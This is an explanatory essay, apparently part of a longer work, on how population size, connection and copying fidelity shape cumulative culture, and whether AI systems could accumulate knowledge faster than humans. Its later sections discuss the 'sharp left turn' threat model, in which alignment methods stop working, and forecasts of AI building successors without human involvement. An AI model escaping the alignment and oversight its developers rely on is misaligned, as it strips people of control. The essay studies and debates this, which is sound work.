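In a sample of 40 small-scale farming and herding societies, population size also accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools, according to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*.

Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such pattern. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported an effect of population size. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk. People may have good reason to make more specialised tools where a failed hunt can mean starvation.

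Henrich and colleagues object that several of these studies used much the same data and measured the wrong population. The Hupa, Karok and Yurok of northern California, for instance, count as three separate groups even though they traded extensively and shared a shell currency. The head counts are doubtful too. One source gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts and another gives 3,900.

Such errors could easily hide a real effect. But the reply makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can blame almost any negative result on contact that nobody measured. A better test would measure who learned from whom before comparing toolkits.

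The positive results are correlations, so they do not show what causes what. Better fishing gear can feed more people, so good tools may be a cause of large populations. Large societies can also support specialists, who become skilled because they spend more time practising. Henrich and colleagues regard specialisation as part of the same process, since people divide up knowledge once there is too much for one person to learn. If so, the number of people who share each skill need not grow with the population.

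### Experiments on groups and teachers

In a laboratory, researchers can decide how many people are in a group and whose work each of them sees. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues varied group size in a computer game, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 players per group. They showed the players how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, which earned more than the arrowhead if it was made well. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Larger groups more often kept both skills and improved on what they had been shown.

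Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in two experiments published in 2014. In the first, people learned to recreate a picture with image-editing software and left instructions for the next generation of participants. Performance improved over ten generations when people could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. The second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined faster when each learner had one teacher than when each had five.

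These experiments are good evidence that group size and access to teachers can affect what people retain, even when learners don't always copy the best person. But Muthukrishna's team changed how many people each learner could see, so their results are more about connection than population size.

Having more teachers can also fail to help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew farther over the generations only when each person had seen one predecessor's work, and the improvement was no greater than people achieved by practising alone. People who saw more predecessors' work had better planes available to copy, but they may have had too much to remember. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The formula leaves out the effort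 real people need to compare teachers and keep track of what each one did.

### Why more connection is not always better

In Henrich's formula, a group has one skill that varies along a single scale, so more contact can only help. But many real problems have several possible solutions, and the one that works best at first may have the least room for improvement. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that in a fully connected group, everyone may adopt that solution before anyone has developed the alternatives.

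Electric cars made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. In 1908 Henry Ford introduced the Model T, which was cheaper and could travel farther before refuelling, and electric cars largely vanished from American roads for a century. This illustrates how an early lead can divert effort from an alternative, but it is not clear that less communication between engineers would have produced a good electric car sooner, because the batteries of the time were poor.

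An experiment by Derex and Boyd in 2016 tested the idea more directly. Groups of the same size played a computer game in which they could improve their solutions along different paths. In some groups every player could see everyone else's work, while in others the players were only partly connected. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best and soon converged on similar solutions. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and produced complex ones that no fully connected group found.

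Complete isolation would not have had the same benefit. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that invent tools, combine them and sometimes lose them. One population ends up with far more tools than two isolated populations half its size combined. This is partly because the model assumes that small populations lose tools more easily, but isolation also prevents people from combining inventions made in different places. An isolated group also cannot relearn what it has lost from neighbours, whereas the Polar Inuit did so when the Baffin Islanders arrived with kayaks.

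Groups probably do best when they are separate enough to try different things but connected enough to share the results. *Population structure drives cultural diversity in finite populations* proposes that communities on Rapa Nui (Easter Island) benefited from this balance because they dealt mainly with close neighbours. In its model, such local contact helps a population retain knowledge, though the archaeological record is too limited to test this closely. How much separation is useful also depends on how connected a society already is. Henrich and Muthukrishna think that people had too little contact with one another for most of history, and that more contact therefore usually sped up innovation.

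### Trading off size, fidelity and variety

A group that cannot grow can still accumulate more by copying more accurately. In the earlier example, where α was 7 and β was 1, a skill needed about 616 learners. If better teaching lowers α to 6 and β stays the same, the skill needs only about 227. A modest gain in accuracy can help as much as nearly tripling the number of learners. Writing and schools may have helped societies partly in this way.

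However, a teaching method that makes copies more accurate may also make them more alike. Suppose a new method cuts α from 7 to 5 but halves β to 0.5. The average learner immediately comes closer to the teacher's skill. But α/β rises to 10, and the group now needs more than 12,000 learners to avoid a long decline, because hardly anyone surpasses the teacher. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* applies this reasoning to people who rely on AI. It also applies to exact copies of an AI system, which add less than the same number of varied learners would if the copies all make the same mistakes.

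Some evidence suggests that variety also matters outside the laboratory. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 that used the diversity of surnames in a county as a rough measure of the diversity of backgrounds and occupations. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and this advantage was greater where surnames were more diverse. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may have chosen to move to diverse counties, so the researchers also looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

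## What AI systems take from human culture and what they miss

If learners do better with more teachers, a language model starts with a large advantage, since its training text comes from millions of people. But those people wrote down only part of what they knew. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) points out that culture always passes from one mind to another through something external, such as speech, a diagram, a hand-made model or a demonstration. An AI system could in principle learn from any of these, but only if somebody has recorded them or the system can observe them.

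### How AI systems could obtain each form of knowledge

Text is the easiest form of human culture for AI systems to inherit. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) points out that people converted nearly all text, pictures and film to digital formats around 2000, which later let developers collect them in bulk. Computer code transfers especially well, because a program is both a description of a method and the method itself. A system that writes code can run it to check whether it works.

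AI systems cover some parts of human culture better than others, however. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare cases. Such models are therefore less reliable on the concerns of small groups and on anything new, and they may give no sign when they are handling a case poorly.

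Developers also train models on images, sound and video, which capture some things that text leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reviews research in which the pictures people made of a concept added to what text revealed about similarities between cultures. It also cites evidence that AI systems combine words, images and sounds differently from people. Recordings leave things out as well. For example, a video of a potter shows where her hands go but not how hard they press.

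A machine can learn tacit skills by watching people or by practising. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* describes the weakness of each method. A system that only watches struggles to tell causes from coincidences. One that only practises may need a huge number of attempts, because a robot can have 200 to 300 separate ways of moving. The two methods work better together. In 2024, Ilija Radosavovic and colleagues first trained a model on records of a simulated humanoid's movements. This first step made the model easier to train by trial and error, and then to use on difficult real terrain.

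A potter's touch is a better test of cultural inheritance than walking, because each generation of potters refines what it learned from the last, whereas infants learn to walk mostly by trial and error. A robot that practised on its own might learn to make good pots without acquiring the potters' touch. If the potters then retired, their way of working would be lost even though the pots were as good as ever.

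Models learn many customs from the traces they leave in novels, etiquette guides and arguments. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reports that a language model trained on the texts of an earlier period could forecast the arguments political partisans would make in later crises. *AI isn't coming for your job. It's coming for your mind* (2026), an essay from Baillie Gifford, an investment firm with stakes in AI developers, describes a study in which AI gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English. Models also learn manners from the tens of thousands of people developers pay to rate their answers. Models are likely to miss customs that seem too obvious to write down, and those of people who write little.

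Knowledge of personal relationships includes whom to ask for help, who owes whom a favour and who can be trusted. Farrell and Shalizi note that people keep track of such things partly through gossip. Little of this knowledge is written down, which is why Jang and Redhead had to question a whole BaYaka village to find out who had taught whom. An AI system could learn some of it from people's messages, or by dealing with the same people for months and keeping notes. But knowing about a friendship is different from being a friend, and a farmer may tell a neighbour of twenty years about a failed crop that she would never mention to an app.

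Tools and factories hold the results of past experiments in their shapes and settings. An AI system can benefit from this knowledge without understanding it. An agent can run a statistics program without knowing the mathematics behind it, just as a person can drive a car without knowing how the engine works. To rebuild or improve a machine, the system would need drawings, records of how the machine behaves, or a specimen to examine. Even these can be incomplete. The circuit diagram of Collins's laser did not specify that one wire had to be short, and the laser depended on it. A photograph of a working laser would have shown the wire, but not that it was important. In a factory, the equivalent details may be scattered among machine settings, suppliers and workers' habits.

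### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think it is a mistake to regard these models mainly as intelligent agents.

Farrell and colleagues compare a language model to a market price. The price of copper reflects a mine closing in one country and a building boom in another, but a buyer needs to know only the price. The price is a lossy summary, meaning that nobody can recover from it everything that went into it. A language model is likewise a lossy summary of a vast body of text, though it can also rearrange what it summarises, for example by turning a plain argument into a flowery one. Farrell and colleagues argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through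 a machine.

Gopnik illustrates the idea with the folktale of stone soup, according to the John Templeton Foundation's account of one of her talks. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken. The villagers' ingredients make the soup good. For AI, the villagers are the people who wrote the training text, labelled data and rated answers.

The comparison helps explain some failures, since lossy summaries go wrong where they leave out something important. Before 2008, for example, central banks watched a few economic indicators and paid little attention to housing. The comparison also shows how much a model depends on human work. But human inventors depend on other people's work too, and this does not prevent a person or a model from adding to it.

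A summary can also contain information that no one person already had. A market price, for example, reflects more than any single trader knows. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that large models could find patterns in human knowledge that no individual can see. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes research that used a field's published literature to predict which discoveries independent scientists would make at nearly the same time. If some discoveries lie that close to existing work, a system trained on the whole literature is well placed to make them.

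Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that the important difference between people and AI systems is that people can test their beliefs against a changing world, revise them and set new goals. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this one day, but thought all existing systems were very far from it.

### Gopnik's distinction between imitation and discovery

A culture needs both imitation and innovation, which Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. Imitation passes on what somebody already knows and allows for modest extensions. For example, someone who has reached a shelf with a short ladder can infer that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. Innovation, which Gopnik also calls discovery, goes beyond the information a learner has received and usually involves trying things out.

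To compare the two abilities, the researchers asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot would work. In the imitation version of the task, participants chose the object that went best with a compass.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool | Which object would do the job |
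|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

GPT-4 was the best of the five models tested. The oldest of the three OpenAI models in the table did far worse than random guessing on the second question, which suggests that it kept choosing the associated object. GPT-4 scored 67 percentage points higher than that model and only 9 points lower than the children. The results showed a weakness in the 2023 models, but they also gave reason to doubt that it would last.

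The second test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes any one of these blocks will light it, and sometimes only a combination will. Because both the machine and the word "blicket" are invented, children cannot rely on what others have told them. Four-year-olds worked out the rules by playing with the blocks, but language models given written descriptions of the children's trials failed to work them out. The models had some prior exposure to the test, however, because researchers have published on it since 2000. Some of the models' answers cited Gopnik's papers as their source.

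*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that agents based on language models reliably identified "any block" rules but failed on "all blocks" rules. Earlier studies had found a similar bias in human adults. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models with less confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's guess, did better on the task.

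In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), a team that again included Gopnik, let people and models run their own tests. Each was given four objects and a machine that responded to some of them, which the researchers called "nexioms". There were 32 possible explanations, because each object could be a nexiom or not (16 combinations) and the machine could respond to any nexiom or only to all of them together.

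Under the "any" rule, a single nexiom lights the machine, so the rule is easy to discover. Under the "all" rule, with two nexioms, every object fails when tested alone. Four tests are still enough if one starts with all the objects and removes them one at a time, putting each back before removing the next. The machine then goes dark only when a nexiom is missing, and two dark results out of four rule out the "any" rule.

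OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials (92%) under the harder "all" rule, compared with 34 of 51 adults (67%). Under the "any" rule, GPT-5 was right every time and 48 of 51 adults were right. In successful trials under the "all" rule, GPT-5 used about 10 tests and adults about 11. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best people searched more efficiently, with 8.5 tests, but this figure comes from six participants selected for high performance. Other models did much worse. DeepSeek's chat model, for example, succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials under the "all" rule.

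The human results also suggest why reading about an experiment may be a poor substitute for doing it. Some adults watched a recording of another participant's tests, so they saw the same evidence. Under the "all" rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. People seem to learn most when the evidence answers a question they have just asked. The researchers did not give models the passive versions of the task, so it is unclear whether the same applies to them.

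### Which claims still hold

Some claims about what AI cannot discover are now out of date. Yiu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large language models were not innovators and could not work out new causal rules from a few trials. GPT-5, already more than a year old, can work out such rules. In March 2026, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* still listed, among common concerns about text-based models, that they cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge. That concern no longer applies to mathematics, where AI systems produced proofs in 2026 that mathematicians had been unable to find.

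The narrower claim that learning to predict human text may not be enough for discovery still stands. The leading models of 2026 are not a test of it, because their developers also train them by trial and error. Success in mathematics also shows little about exploring the physical world, since proofs don't require physical experiments.

Gopnik still defends the distinction. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) uses three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child, to explain what AI lacks. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she said that a system would be more like a two-year-old if it could explore the external world on its own and change its mind because of what it found. GPT-5 did something like this with the nexiom machine, but in a text-based world with four objects and a question set by someone else.

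Her broader view allows for such uneven abilities. In UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking*, she argues that there is no single all-purpose intelligence. Exploitation means pursuing a goal effectively, while exploration means trying things to learn how the world works. Proving someone else's conjecture is closer to exploitation, although finding the proof may involve a good deal of exploration.

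### AlphaZero and learning from experience

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the clearest early case of a machine making discoveries without human examples. Unlike AlphaGo, it did not train on human games. It began with the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess) and a neural network with random weights, so its first games were nearly random.

For any position, the network estimates two things: how promising each legal move is, p, and who will probably win, v. Before each move, a search program uses these estimates to look ahead along the more promising lines of play. The search produces a better set of move preferences, π, than the network had at first. When the game ends, the result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training algorithm then changes the weights to reduce this error:

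error = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first part is large when the network predicted the winner poorly. The second, a sum over the legal moves, is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search favored. The full formula also includes a small penalty for large network weights. As the network improves, the next search starts from better estimates and finds still better moves. AlphaZero therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates an improved version of its own play.

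AlphaZero showed that a system can reach superhuman skill at chess without inheriting any strategy from people. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The full training run included some 44 million games, more than any human could play, so its success is not evidence that machines learn efficiently from experience.

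AlphaZero still relied on human culture for the games, their rules and the training method. Board games are unusually easy to learn from because a program can simulate them perfectly and the result is always clear. Mathematics is similar when a computer can check each step of a proof. Farming is much harder to learn from because a trial takes a season, the weather changes from year to year, and people may disagree about whether a higher yield is worth poorer soil.

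Muthukrishna gives AI a larger role than the cultural-technology view does. According to Baillie Gifford, he argues that people have learned through three systems: genetic evolution over hundreds or thousands of generations, cultural evolution over hundreds or thousands of years, and individual learning within a lifetime. He considers AI a fourth system, which searches the whole record of human culture for patterns that neither cultural evolution nor individual intelligence would find. The essay's example is AlphaGo, which found new strategies that human players then studied.

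This description fits language models better than it fits AlphaZero, which had no cultural record to search and learned more as an individual does, by trial and error. The most capable recent systems do both, learning a great deal from text and then practising on problems with checkable answers. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate, which covers both language models and AlphaZero.

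### Whether AI systems keep learning after release

People learn throughout their lives, often without meaning to. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, argues that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once developers release them. The models' weights stay fixed, so if conditions change, experts have to collect new data and adapt the model or build a new one. Farrell and Shalizi add that training the largest models is so expensive that developers update them infrequently.

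Dupoux and colleagues contrast this with a toddler who has a new toy. She may shake it, watch another child use it, listen to an adult's instructions or pause to imagine what else it could do. Standard AI training separates these ways of learning and runs through them in an order engineers set in advance. The three researchers propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that decides when to use each.

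Their claim is right about the weights but too strong about behaviour. GPT-5 could not identify which objects mattered at the start of each nexiom trial, but it usually could by the end, although its weights had not changed. An agent that saves such a result to a file can use it the next day, so by any ordinary standard it has learned something since its release.

Notes have limits, however. The agent must find and reread the right one each time, and a mistaken note can mislead every agent that relies on it. Notes also store only what an agent can put into words. A person who practises welding gets better at it even if she can't explain why, but an agent with fixed weights gains no such skill from practice. Developers can partly close this gap by training the next model on records of what earlier agents did, but the weights change only when somebody runs the training.

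On the bean farm, an agent could record in a file that seeds need a shorter soak when the soil is cold, and any agent that read the file would know this the next morning. But an agent would need a sensor, many trials and another round of training to learn to judge by touch when a seed is ready.

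## Whether AI systems could accumulate knowledge faster than humans

If an AI agent learned to judge a soaked seed by touch, its developers could give the skill to every copy at once, which no farmer can do for her apprentices. In *Joseph Henrich*, an interview with the anthropologist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that advantages like this could let AI systems build a culture far beyond any that people have built. Henrich found the idea interesting but had doubts about where the new ideas would come from.

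### Patel's argument

Patel had in mind future systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer. Such systems could skip most of the time that people spend learning from one another. Henrich said that men in foraging societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties, but the best hunters are 36 to 40. At 18, a hunter does not yet bring home enough food for himself. A copied agent would start out as good as the best hunter. A developer could also spread the cost of training an agent over all its copies, and so could afford to train it in every academic field.

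Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* extends this from individuals to teams. A company could copy a whole group of agents that work well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects. Human companies tend to lose their culture as people leave or die, whereas an AI company could keep its staff exactly as they were in its best years.

As well as words, AI models could send each other their internal states, the numbers they compute while working, which might convey tacit knowledge. Patel imagines a central system that sends out specialised copies of itself and then absorbs what each one has learned. In a footnote, Patel adds that agents may still do better with words or other symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into a useful insight.

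Finally, the number of agents would depend only on how much computing power their owners could buy, and each agent could in effect interact with all the others. Patel suggested that the agents would see humanity much as we see isolated Tasmania.

Patel is 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work. Some parts of it are more speculative than others. Developers already copy models routinely, but merging what many copies have learned is harder, because further training can damage a model's existing skills.

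The argument is about societies of AI systems, not one very intelligent system. Henrich agreed when Patel suggested that Henrich's work makes a single superintelligence seem less formidable.

### Henrich's replies

Henrich told Patel that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but that a huge number of innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. This happened when Greenland hunters made crude versions of Jens Reimer's kayak rudder. Perfect copying would prevent such accidents.

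Patel answered that language models already make plenty of mistakes, and that their tendency to make things up may not be so different from creativity. Henrich conceded that there might be a way to harness it. Random variation is easy to add, since models usually generate words partly at random, but useful variation is harder. Two copies of a model may word their answers differently and still miss the same possibility.

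Chance meetings are another source of ideas. Henrich described a study of Silicon Valley that used mobile phone data and found that companies whose employees went to the same coffee shops were more likely to cite one another's patents. The internet lets people exchange ideas without meeting, but Henrich said it has produced less innovation than his theory would suggest, and he does not fully know why. Direct flights between two cities still increase the flow of ideas between them, perhaps because people need to build trust before they share much.

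AI agents may not need to socialize with copies of themselves to trust them. But they could share information too widely. If every agent reads everything, they may all pursue the same promising lead, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

Henrich also worried about a system with too few shocks. Recessions, bad weather, wars and pandemics keep giving people new problems and new information. A lack of such shocks is a serious concern for agents that work only in simulations or learn mainly from one another's writing, but agents that ran farms and factories would face droughts and broken machines as people do.

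Henrich replied that some of the most important inventions in history were ways of getting people to cooperate, such as religions with powerful gods who punish wrongdoing. He also argues that one branch of Christianity broke up Europe's extended families into small monogamous households, which eventually helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Nobody planned this, and he was not sure that an AI system would have thought of it.

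Patel thought this example might favour AI. Nobody knows how to copy SpaceX, but if its staff were AI systems, one could copy the whole organisation, try out different versions and keep whichever worked best. That seems plausible for institutions made up of AI agents, where a trial might take hours, but an institution for people can take generations to show its effects, no matter how fast its designer thinks.

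Henrich replied that an organisation copied too exactly may stop working a decade later because its surroundings have changed. He suggested keeping many different versions as a remedy. His objections therefore leave open the possibility that AI systems could accumulate knowledge quickly, but they show that a large population of agents would need variety and contact with the outside world to do so.

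### How much uniformity could cost

Henrich's population-size formula gives a rough sense of how much variety matters. It describes people who copy a skill imperfectly, so applying it to AI systems is an illustration and not a forecast. As before, α is the typical loss in copying and β is the spread in learners' results. For a difficult skill with α/β = 7, a million independent learners would improve in each generation by:

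−7β + β(0.577 + ln 1,000,000) ≈ 7.4β

Now suppose that the million learners are copies of a few models and tend to make the same mistakes and the same discoveries. If they act like only 100 independent learners, the change is:

−7β + β(0.577 + ln 100) ≈ −1.8β

The skill would deteriorate even with a million agents practising it. The figure of 100 is invented, and the true number would depend on how differently the agents think and what they have experienced. Experiments on groups of AI agents are a better guide to this than the number of copies.

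But the decline in this example comes entirely from the copying loss, α, which exact copying removes because an exact copy of the best agent is just as good. Exact copying also removes the lucky mistakes, so β is zero too, and the formula gives no change. The agents forget nothing, and they improve only if they deliberately search for something better.

A small change to the model shows what this search could achieve. Suppose that in each round every agent tries one variation on the best known method. Most variations make things worse, so the typical result falls 7β below the existing method, with the same lopsided spread as before. The agents keep the old method unless somebody finds a better one. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is then:

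1 − exp(−N × exp(−7))

| Independent attempts per round | Chance of an improvement | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 7.4β |
| 100 | About 9% | 0.09β |

With exact copying, the uniform population improves instead of declining, but about 80 times more slowly than a varied population of the same size.

However, rounds need not last a human generation. If the uniform agents completed one round a day, they would gain 7.4β in less than three months. A group of AI systems could therefore make up for a great deal of uniformity by working quickly, at least until improvements became harder to find. Its speed would depend mainly on how long it takes to test an idea.

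### How fast AI systems could test ideas

The AI researcher Quintin Pope described one form of deliberate search in a debate under Mowshowitz (2023), *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. A model produces many answers, and a checker scores them. Developers train a new model on the best answers, then repeat the process with that model. The models keep improving as long as the checker's scores reflect real quality.

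The method suits board games and mathematical proofs, whose results a computer can check. Pope noted that most important fields have no quick and reliable test of quality, such as one for deciding which of two scientific theories or military strategies is better. In most fields, he expects that the scores will eventually diverge from real quality and that more rounds will then stop helping.

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Henrich's work, argues that AI systems face the same slow trial and error as people. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, surpassed centuries of human experience of Go within days, but only because playing against itself gave it practically unlimited data. Nobody can generate data about the real world that way. The essay poses a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

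The papers would probably be more useful, which is a good reason not to expect a brilliant system to work everything out by thought alone. It is a weaker reason to think AI systems would learn as slowly as people do, because they could run more experiments at once, analyze the results more carefully and share them immediately. A million agents working to improve the treatment for bean seed could plan thousands of test plots and compare them all by the evening of the harvest, but they would still have to wait for the beans to grow.

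### Shah's objection

Patel and Henrich both treat AI progress as something a population achieves. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that advanced AI systems may not need much social learning. In his view, people needed it because their brains are small and their lives are short.

Shah was responding to an essay about a model by Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, in which animals can use costly brain tissue either to solve problems alone or to learn from others. The cost of a brain in their model rises with the square of its size, so one very large brain is much more expensive than many small ones. Suppose a species needs 100 units of problem-solving capacity. It could put them all in one brain, or give 100 brains one unit each, plus two more units for learning what the others have found out. Shah thinks the cost of an AI system rises only in proportion to its size, which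 reverses the result:

| | One large learner | 100 small learners who share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises with the square of size | 100² = 10,000 | 100 × 3² = 900 |
| Cost rises in proportion to size | 100 | 100 × 3 = 300 |

An AI system also need not age or die, so it would not have to pass its knowledge on to a successor. Shah accepts that AI systems will learn from the human record, because that lets them use what people already know, but he disagrees about how they would progress beyond it.

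Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, puts even less weight on imitation. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of a later interview with Patel, reports that Sutton considers imitation secondary to trial and error even in humans. He thinks that understanding how a squirrel learns would take researchers almost all the way to human-level AI. He may be right about the basic mechanisms of learning, but this does not explain why the Polar Inuit, whose brains were as capable as anyone's, went without kayaks for forty years until other people taught them how to make one.

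Shah's argument depends on computation rising in proportion to a model's size, which is only partly true. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so doubling a model's size can roughly quadruple the computation. A single learner also cannot watch a thousand bean crops grow in different places unless it can be in all of them. If copies of it watch the crops and report back, they are learning socially.

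The two positions are closer than they appear, because the central system in Patel's essay, which absorbs whatever its copies learn, could count either as one learner with a million bodies or as a population with excellent communication. Shah gives a good reason to think that AI systems could do without apprenticeships and successive generations, but he does not show that a single learner would learn faster than many learners who share what they find.

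### Pope's case against a second human leap

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce humans. Some people expect AI to make a similar leap, and cite human evolution as a precedent. One of them, Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become capable across many fields while the methods that kept them aligned with human goals stop working.

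*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and culture prevented much of this loss in humans. Pope estimates that a brain adjusts itself about twice a second, or 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step in the same period. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

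This estimate treats an adjustment in a brain as comparable to a step of evolution, and the fraction that culture preserves is a guess. But the gap is so large that both could be off by a factor of a hundred and culture would still be faster than evolution. The leap requires no sudden improvement in human brains, which fits the cultural account of human success.

Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it across millions of training runs for much smaller ones. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only a ninth as much as the newest one. Reusing all that earlier training would help a little, but it would not produce a leap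 anything like the human one.

### What started human culture

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody understands the origin of human culture well enough to draw this conclusion. Many animals pass on what they have learned, as when their young imitate them or beavers inherit dams. Monkeys have many brain cells that respond both when they do something and when they see another animal do it, which Kulveit thinks could support a great deal of imitation. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy gain, it is odd that only humans began to accumulate it quickly.

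Kulveit suggests that the decisive change may have been something like symbolic language. He compares it to connecting a modem to an old telephone line, which suddenly lets far more information travel over the same wire. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an overview of the debate, lists accurate imitation and new social structures as other candidates. If a small change of this kind led humans to accumulate knowledge much faster, a small change might do the same among AI systems.

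Pope answered that other animals' channels for passing on knowledge are already full. Each generation gets about the same head start from its parents and adds nothing lasting to it, while human culture keeps growing. Kulveit disagreed that the channels were full and thought it more likely that passing on more was not worth it for the animals.

In his interview with Patel, Henrich suggests why so few species have accumulated culture. When a group knows little worth copying, its members do better using their brains to solve problems alone, so culture never starts to accumulate. Henrich thinks several things helped our ancestors get past this point. The climate began to change slowly enough that their parents' knowledge was still useful, but fast enough that it eventually went out of date. They had hands that could use tools. Predators probably forced them to live in large groups, where someone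 was more likely to be doing something worth copying.

AI systems start with a huge stock of human knowledge, so they do not face this difficulty. This weakens the case that they will repeat the human leap for the same reason humans made it. They may have already received most of the benefit when developers first trained them on human text.

Kulveit is still right that the cause remains uncertain. Winters and Charbonneau write in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* that only humans can keep changing their culture cumulatively without an apparent limit. But *Beyond social learning* argues that researchers have focused so much on social learning that they have neglected other causes of cumulative culture, such as how brains work and how populations are structured. An explanation based only on how much knowledge survives each generation may therefore omit important causes.

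Kulveit also questions how efficient AI learning is, since GPT-4 retained nothing a user taught it after a conversation ended. Saved notes and later training now preserve some of what agents learn, but much of it is still lost when they finish a task. This loss looks similar to the waste Pope describes in animals. Pope's comparison covers the computing power used to train models, but not what they could learn while people use them.

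Nobody knows how much AI systems would gain if they kept everything they learned. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* imagined a system that learned as efficiently as a person but had a much larger memory. If each of its 10 trillion pieces of training text counted as one second of experience, it would have about 317,000 years of experience. The commenter thought such a system would advance explosively, but did not expect researchers to build it in one step.

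### Whether AI research could produce a comparable gain

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Pope that even if AI systems cannot repeat the human leap, they could find another gain of similar size. Pope says AI progress could become very fast if AI systems took over AI research or sought out the data they need to acquire new skills. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would introduce a way of learning thousands of times faster than everything before it.

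Mowshowitz thinks AI systems that became as good at research as people could speed up progress by orders of magnitude, because they could work faster and in many copies. He imagines a few years in which AI helps researchers more and more, followed by months in which people are mostly no longer involved, a shift that would be sudden enough for practical purposes.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether human evolution is evidence at all. Suppose that learning systems have a general tendency to make sudden leaps, and that this would have made the human leap certain. Pope believes the leap was certain even without such a tendency, in which case it is no evidence for one. But if the leap had only an even chance without the tendency, its happening doubles the odds that the tendency exists. Mowshowitz points out that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people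 would surely have taken this as a sign that AI would be gradual too. Pope's answer requires great confidence about what caused the human leap, and Kulveit disputes that confidence.

Evidence about AI research is more useful on this question than evidence about early humans. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, a view he calls reluctant. His forecast does not cover how much faster the research would go once people were no longer necessary.

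Whether AI systems could accumulate knowledge faster than humans depends on what slows research down. If half of a project's time goes on thinking and writing code and half on waiting for experiments, doing the thinking and coding instantly would only double its speed. A tenfold gain would require AI systems to spend less time on experiments too, for example by learning more from small ones. People have already made some progress on this. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, the developers predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

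## The argument that AI systems would add to a shared stock of knowledge

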